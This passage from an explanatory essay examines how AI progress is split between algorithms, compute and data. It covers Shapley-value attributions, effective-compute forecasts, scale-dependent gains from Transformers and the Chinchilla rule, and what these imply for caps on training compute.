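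Erdil and Besiroglu's doubling time is shorter than the 16 months of Hernandez and Brown, but its interval of 4 to 25 months easily includes 16, so there may be no real disagreement. Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons for the difference. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. This probably explains little, since the halving time in their own table is still 7.7 months for a target of 60%. The second is that Hernandez and Brown missed improvements in the software libraries that run networks on graphics chips. This is not very convincing either, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time.

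### Crediting a joint gain

A doubling time does not give the fraction of the accuracy improvement that came from algorithms. That fraction is hard to work out because, with S-shaped curves, the effect of a better algorithm depends on how much compute and data the network already has.

Some new algorithms help only in combination with more compute, and it isn't obvious which of the two should get the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He added modern techniques and cut its error rate by more than half with the same number of original images, though he also trained it for 80 passes instead of 23. But a miniature Vision Transformer, a design that does very well in large networks, could not match the older design when given about the same compute.

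Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's accuracy depends on its algorithm and its compute as follows:

| | Old compute | More compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 50% | 58% |
| New algorithm | 62% | 80% |

The total gain is 30 points. If the new algorithm comes first, it adds 12 points and the compute then adds 18. If the compute comes first, it adds 8 points and the algorithm then adds 22. The algorithm's share of the gain is therefore 40% if it comes first and 73% if it comes second.

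The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages each factor's contribution over all the possible orders of adding the factors. The algorithm is credited with 17 points, the average of 12 and 22, and compute with 13, the average of 18 and 8. The algorithmic share is 57%.

The algorithm adds 12 points alone and compute adds 8, but together they add 30, so 10 points require both. The Shapley value gives each half of these 10 points, which leads to the same answer as before. This equal split is a convention that doesn't follow from the four accuracies. Dividing all 30 points in proportion to the separate gains would give the algorithm 18 and compute 12, for an algorithmic share of 60%. In the SAT experiment of Fichte and colleagues, new software and new hardware each added 37 solved problems alone, and together they added 111, so the Shapley value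 would credit each with half the gain.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered three causes (the year, the compute and the number of images), so they averaged over the six possible orders of changing them. They calculated all the intermediate accuracies from the fitted equation, because nobody has trained a network with 2012 algorithms and the compute and data of a much later network.

### The shares

The table gives the results for six pairs of networks. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, from 2015 and 2016, were trained on the same number of images as AlexNet. BiT-L and the two Vision Transformers, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e, came later and were trained on more images.

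| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Across the eleven pairs in the paper, the algorithmic share ranges from 25% to 71%. It is lowest for the step from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, where compute accounts for about half. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) summarises the split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. Those figures fit the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 well, but they overstate the algorithmic share for every pair that starts with a ResNet.

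The algorithmic share is smaller for the later pairs because compute and data grew faster. The equation has one rate of algorithmic progress for the whole period, so it could not have detected a slowdown in algorithms.

The shares are almost the same whether accuracy is measured in percentage points or in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Algorithms account for 65% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 on both scales, and their share of the gain from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 is 30% in percentage points and 29% in log-odds. According to the equation, algorithms that save compute contributed 4 to 11 times as much of the gain as algorithms that make better use of data.

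The uncertainty in the doubling time matters much more, and the table has no error margins to reflect it. By a rough calculation, if algorithms took 25 months to match a doubling of compute, instead of 8, their share of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 would drop from 65% to about 40%. If they took 4 months, it would rise to nearly 80%.

### What the data can support

The dataset had only 124 networks, most of them from the later years, so quite different sets of coefficients fitted it almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions that pull each coefficient towards zero unless there is enough evidence against it. Without these, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. The compute estimates add further error. If a network's chips achieved 15% of their peak speed rather than the assumed 30%, its compute was half the estimate,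 and the equation would be off by the equivalent of eight months of algorithmic progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because the data were too sparse to estimate a separate level for each year. They warned readers not to conclude from this that the rate was constant. *Algorithmic progress in language models* later tested for a change in the rate of progress in language modeling and found no strong evidence of one, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest change.

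A deeper problem is that the equation uses the calendar year as a stand-in for algorithm quality, which treats all networks from the same year as equally advanced. In practice, developers' algorithms differ, and developers decide how much compute to buy partly based on how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can bias the result in either direction. If developers with better algorithms also train larger networks, some of the gains from their algorithms are attributed to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better algorithms lead developers to use less compute, the estimate is too high.

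Whitfill simulated this with the dates and dataset sizes of real language models and an assumed rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better algorithms tended to go with more data, and 93% when they tended to go with less. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, but the problem applies to almost any study of this kind. Differences between developers can be large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made a Shapley split of the variation in 809 language models' scores and found that the developer explained more of it than the release period did.

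The equation also assumes that a year of better algorithms multiplies effective compute by the same factor for small networks as for large ones. Karpathy's miniature Vision Transformer and Erdil and Besiroglu's own remarks about designs that help only at scale suggest otherwise. If the benefit of a new design grows with compute, the year coefficient includes some of the effect of larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that for language models, growth in compute may explain most of what earlier studies attributed to the passage of time.

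Finally, the compute share includes the effect of extra spending, so it is not a hardware share in Grace's sense. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and "hardware" contributed about equally, but they measured compute. If faster chips supplied only a quarter of the growth in compute, as Epoch AI estimates for more recent models, they would account for only about 11 percentage points of a 45% compute share.

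## How the splits support effective compute, and the assumptions this needs

Forecasters use results like these to estimate how fast AI will improve if compute and algorithms both keep growing. Many combine the two in a single number:

effective compute = physical training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older algorithms. If today's algorithms need only a tenth of the compute that older ones did, a training run of 10^25 operations counts as 10^26 operations of effective compute.

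The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about 5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of 10- to 30-fold a year. On a log scale, algorithms account for 30% to 53% of that growth. Over five years, physical compute would grow about 3,000-fold, and effective compute between 100,000-fold and 24 million-fold.

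*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also separates better hardware from higher spending. It multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold in compute per dollar, 2.5-fold in investment and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency, and rounds the result, 11.25, down to 10. On a log scale, algorithms supply 45% of the growth, spending 38% and hardware 17%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses about 10-fold yearly growth in effective training compute. It multiplies this by 2.5-fold growth in compute for running models, and concludes that AI research labour could grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%.

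### From past rates to forecasts

In an early estimate of effective compute, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got a 7.5 million-fold increase. They called the estimate "somewhat defensible" and doubted that the 25-fold gain represented AI as a whole.

Ajeya Cotra needed a rate of algorithmic progress for her 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and a summary of Grace's rates, then lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years. She did this because the historical studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative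 model, so any progress towards making one cheaper to train had to come indirectly.

In its 2023 Direct Approach model, Epoch AI instead used Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. It multiplied this by a factor for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be, and capped the total gain. Both the factor and the cap came from polls of its own staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on the same study's doubling time of about nine months.

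The gain depends heavily on the rate chosen. Over ten years, Cotra's halving time gives a 16-fold gain, Hernandez and Brown's gives about 180-fold, and Epoch AI's unadjusted rate gives 10,000-fold.

### What the formula adds to the historical results

The historical studies support the fairly modest claim that algorithms have mattered about as much as hardware or, in the AI studies, as compute. Effective compute also assumes that the gain from better algorithms is the same at every scale of training and grows over time whether or not compute grows. If the gain depends on compute, more compute raises both factors in the formula, and a halt in compute growth also halts some of the growth labelled "algorithmic".

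Sherry and Thompson's results for different input sizes and Christiano's reasons for testing chess engines on two generations of hardware had already cast doubt on the first assumption. A product of two separate factors also has no natural term for a gain that hardware and algorithms produce together. The Shapley value at least divides such a gain between them.

The most influential estimate for language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, takes both assumptions over from the work on image recognition. Anson Ho and his co-authors collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

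loss = E + A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

Parameters are the network's adjustable weights, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Each effective quantity is the actual quantity multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × data, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

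Ho and his co-authors also tried equations in which α and β could change over time, so that newer algorithms would gain more from scale. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred equation, so the historical data were not enough to determine whether a single multiplier was correct.

### Gains at small and large scale

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the study of language models implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. The models' training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, so algorithms supplied 38% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues then ran experiments to look for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain.

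The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the method for encoding word order, and measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes combined, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for three innovations they had not tested brought the total to 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

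Scale could explain much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for Transformers and compute^−0.067 for LSTMs. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

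C^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ C^1.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute widens the gap by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of compute.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules that favoured larger networks. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found with their Chinchilla model that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The two rules give similar results near 10^20 operations, but the older one becomes less efficient than the newer one as compute increases beyond that. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to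 calculate the gain from switching to the newer rule, but they do not know which rule the developers of many past models followed.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for typical notable models in 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by the 2020 rule | 352-fold | 72% |
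| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes with the same benefit at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained and might come from better data, innovations outside the experiments, or errors in the extrapolation.

At 10^16 operations, by contrast, the total gain from algorithms may have been only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues credit Moore's law with 32-fold over a decade, so hardware would have contributed more than algorithms at this scale. On a log scale, the algorithmic share of progress from these two causes is 46% for the small training runs and 70% for the large ones, even though the history of innovations is the same in both cases.

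### Dependence on the baseline

A scale-dependent improvement also makes the yearly rate of progress depend on the old algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. All use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text.

Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers, which use the whole network every time, it doesn't grow at all, because the mixture of experts saves a constant factor of 2. Nobody has to invent anything during the series to produce the 63%. Compute in notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year, and every increase widens the old gap between LSTMs and Transformers. (The rounded exponents above imply growth of about 70% a year, close to the published figure.)

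The estimate of zero growth relative to dense Transformers assumes that a mixture of experts saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute. If so, the comparison with dense Transformers might show some growth. This would strengthen the main argument, because even more of the apparent progress would come from scaling up an existing idea.

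A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs therefore risks misjudging what caused past progress. The forecaster can get the past total right and still overestimate what new algorithms would achieve without larger training runs.

### Data in the residual

Studies that estimate algorithmic progress from the dates of models also credit algorithms with the gains from better training data, because their equations include the quantity of data but usually not its quality. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for this reason. He suspects that most of this progress came from data, as developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text.

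A September 2026 experiment separated the effects of better data and better training recipes at small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these, with up to 10^19 operations. Losses measured on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest scale, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the sum of these separately measured gains.

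The separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a combined gain of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. How much of the gain is credited to data therefore depends on whether one changes the data or the recipe first, much as the split between algorithms and compute depended on order in image recognition.

The experiment also leaves out the largest change in the table above, the switch to the Transformer, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, already used one. That fits the small post-2017 gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. It is uncertain whether the result holds for large models. Careful filtering may matter most for small networks, which have little capacity to spare for poor text, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering became counterproductive with enough compute. Better recipes may also have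 made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small runs cannot show.

Synthetic data also makes compute harder to account for. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used for BERT itself. Ho points out that such methods reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability without necessarily letting a developer go beyond it, so the saving does not translate into effective compute at the frontier.

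### How far off could the historical rate be?

The selection bias Whitfill described could have made the 2024 estimate for language models much too high. Controlled experiments that hold algorithms fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, whereas the historical study of language models found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of a year divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the estimated rate nine times too high.

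Applying this correction to the whole estimate would lengthen an 8-month halving time to six years. Whitfill presents the factor of nine only as a first pass, because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and his co-authors had attributed the difference in exponents to the scale of the models in their dataset, but Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of their paper.

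Gundlach and colleagues' experiments have a different weakness, which is their small scale. Their LSTMs used less than about 10^17 operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives the total as 6,930-fold, about twice the 3,360-fold in the later version. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since researchers have tuned them far less than Transformers. The evidence that scale matters is good, but the total at frontier scale is a rough extrapolation.

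Other evidence suggests that progress is fast even without larger training runs. Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model used about the same training compute but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He estimates gains of 2- to 5-fold a year from comparisons like this. Both models are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain the gain, although better data and the Chinchilla rule might. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and attributes the fall to algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed and fairly low target.

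Ho also notes that capabilities rose in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent improvements cannot easily explain this, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 study's estimate, his includes post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. Part of his evidence comes from benchmark studies such as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which found a fall of about 6-fold a year but assumed the same rate at every scale because it lacked the data to test this.

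A 10-fold gain each year would compound to a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Ho himself finds this hard to believe, given how similar the two models' algorithms are. He thinks data and scale-dependence both contributed, but isn't sure that together they explain a gain that large.

### If compute stops growing

The disagreement has little effect on forecasts while compute keeps growing as before, since past rates of algorithmic progress already include any contribution from compute. It matters if growth in compute slows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a case in which AI companies cut their investment because they earn too little revenue. Progress would then depend more on algorithms. Under the effective-compute formula, the 2- to 6-fold yearly gain from algorithms would continue.

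Cunningham and colleagues contrast that formula with an extreme alternative, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

- **Single multiplier:** capability = A × T
- **Extreme scale-dependence:** capability = min(A, T) × T

In the second equation, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues' work conclusively rules out a single multiplier, which seems too strong a claim given how small the experiments were. Cunningham and colleagues still use a single multiplier to calculate whether AI could sustain an acceleration in its own development, and they acknowledge the problem.

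They also offer a more optimistic explanation for why past algorithms favoured large training runs. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well with it and had little reason to look for ones suited to a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find algorithms that make much better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already try to do. The historical record would then understate what algorithms can achieve at constant compute, because few people with large budgets were looking for such algorithms.

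Forethought gives another reason why past progress may be a poor guide. Using an earlier version of the experiments, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the historical path of compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 operations. Holding compute constant lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the remaining gain comes from the Transformer. This suggests that progress would slow if compute stopped growing. But if compute stopped growing at a much higher level, researchers might have many useful algorithms to try that nobody could have tested before, and progress could continue for some time.

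These possibilities affect proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. One proposal that Forethought discusses would set the limit at 10^24 operations and also restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would be equivalent to one 243 times larger that used the original algorithms. If most of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, the limit would hold back capabilities for longer and the restrictions on research would be less necessary. But a permanent limit would give developers the strongest incentive yet to look for algorithms that perform well within it.
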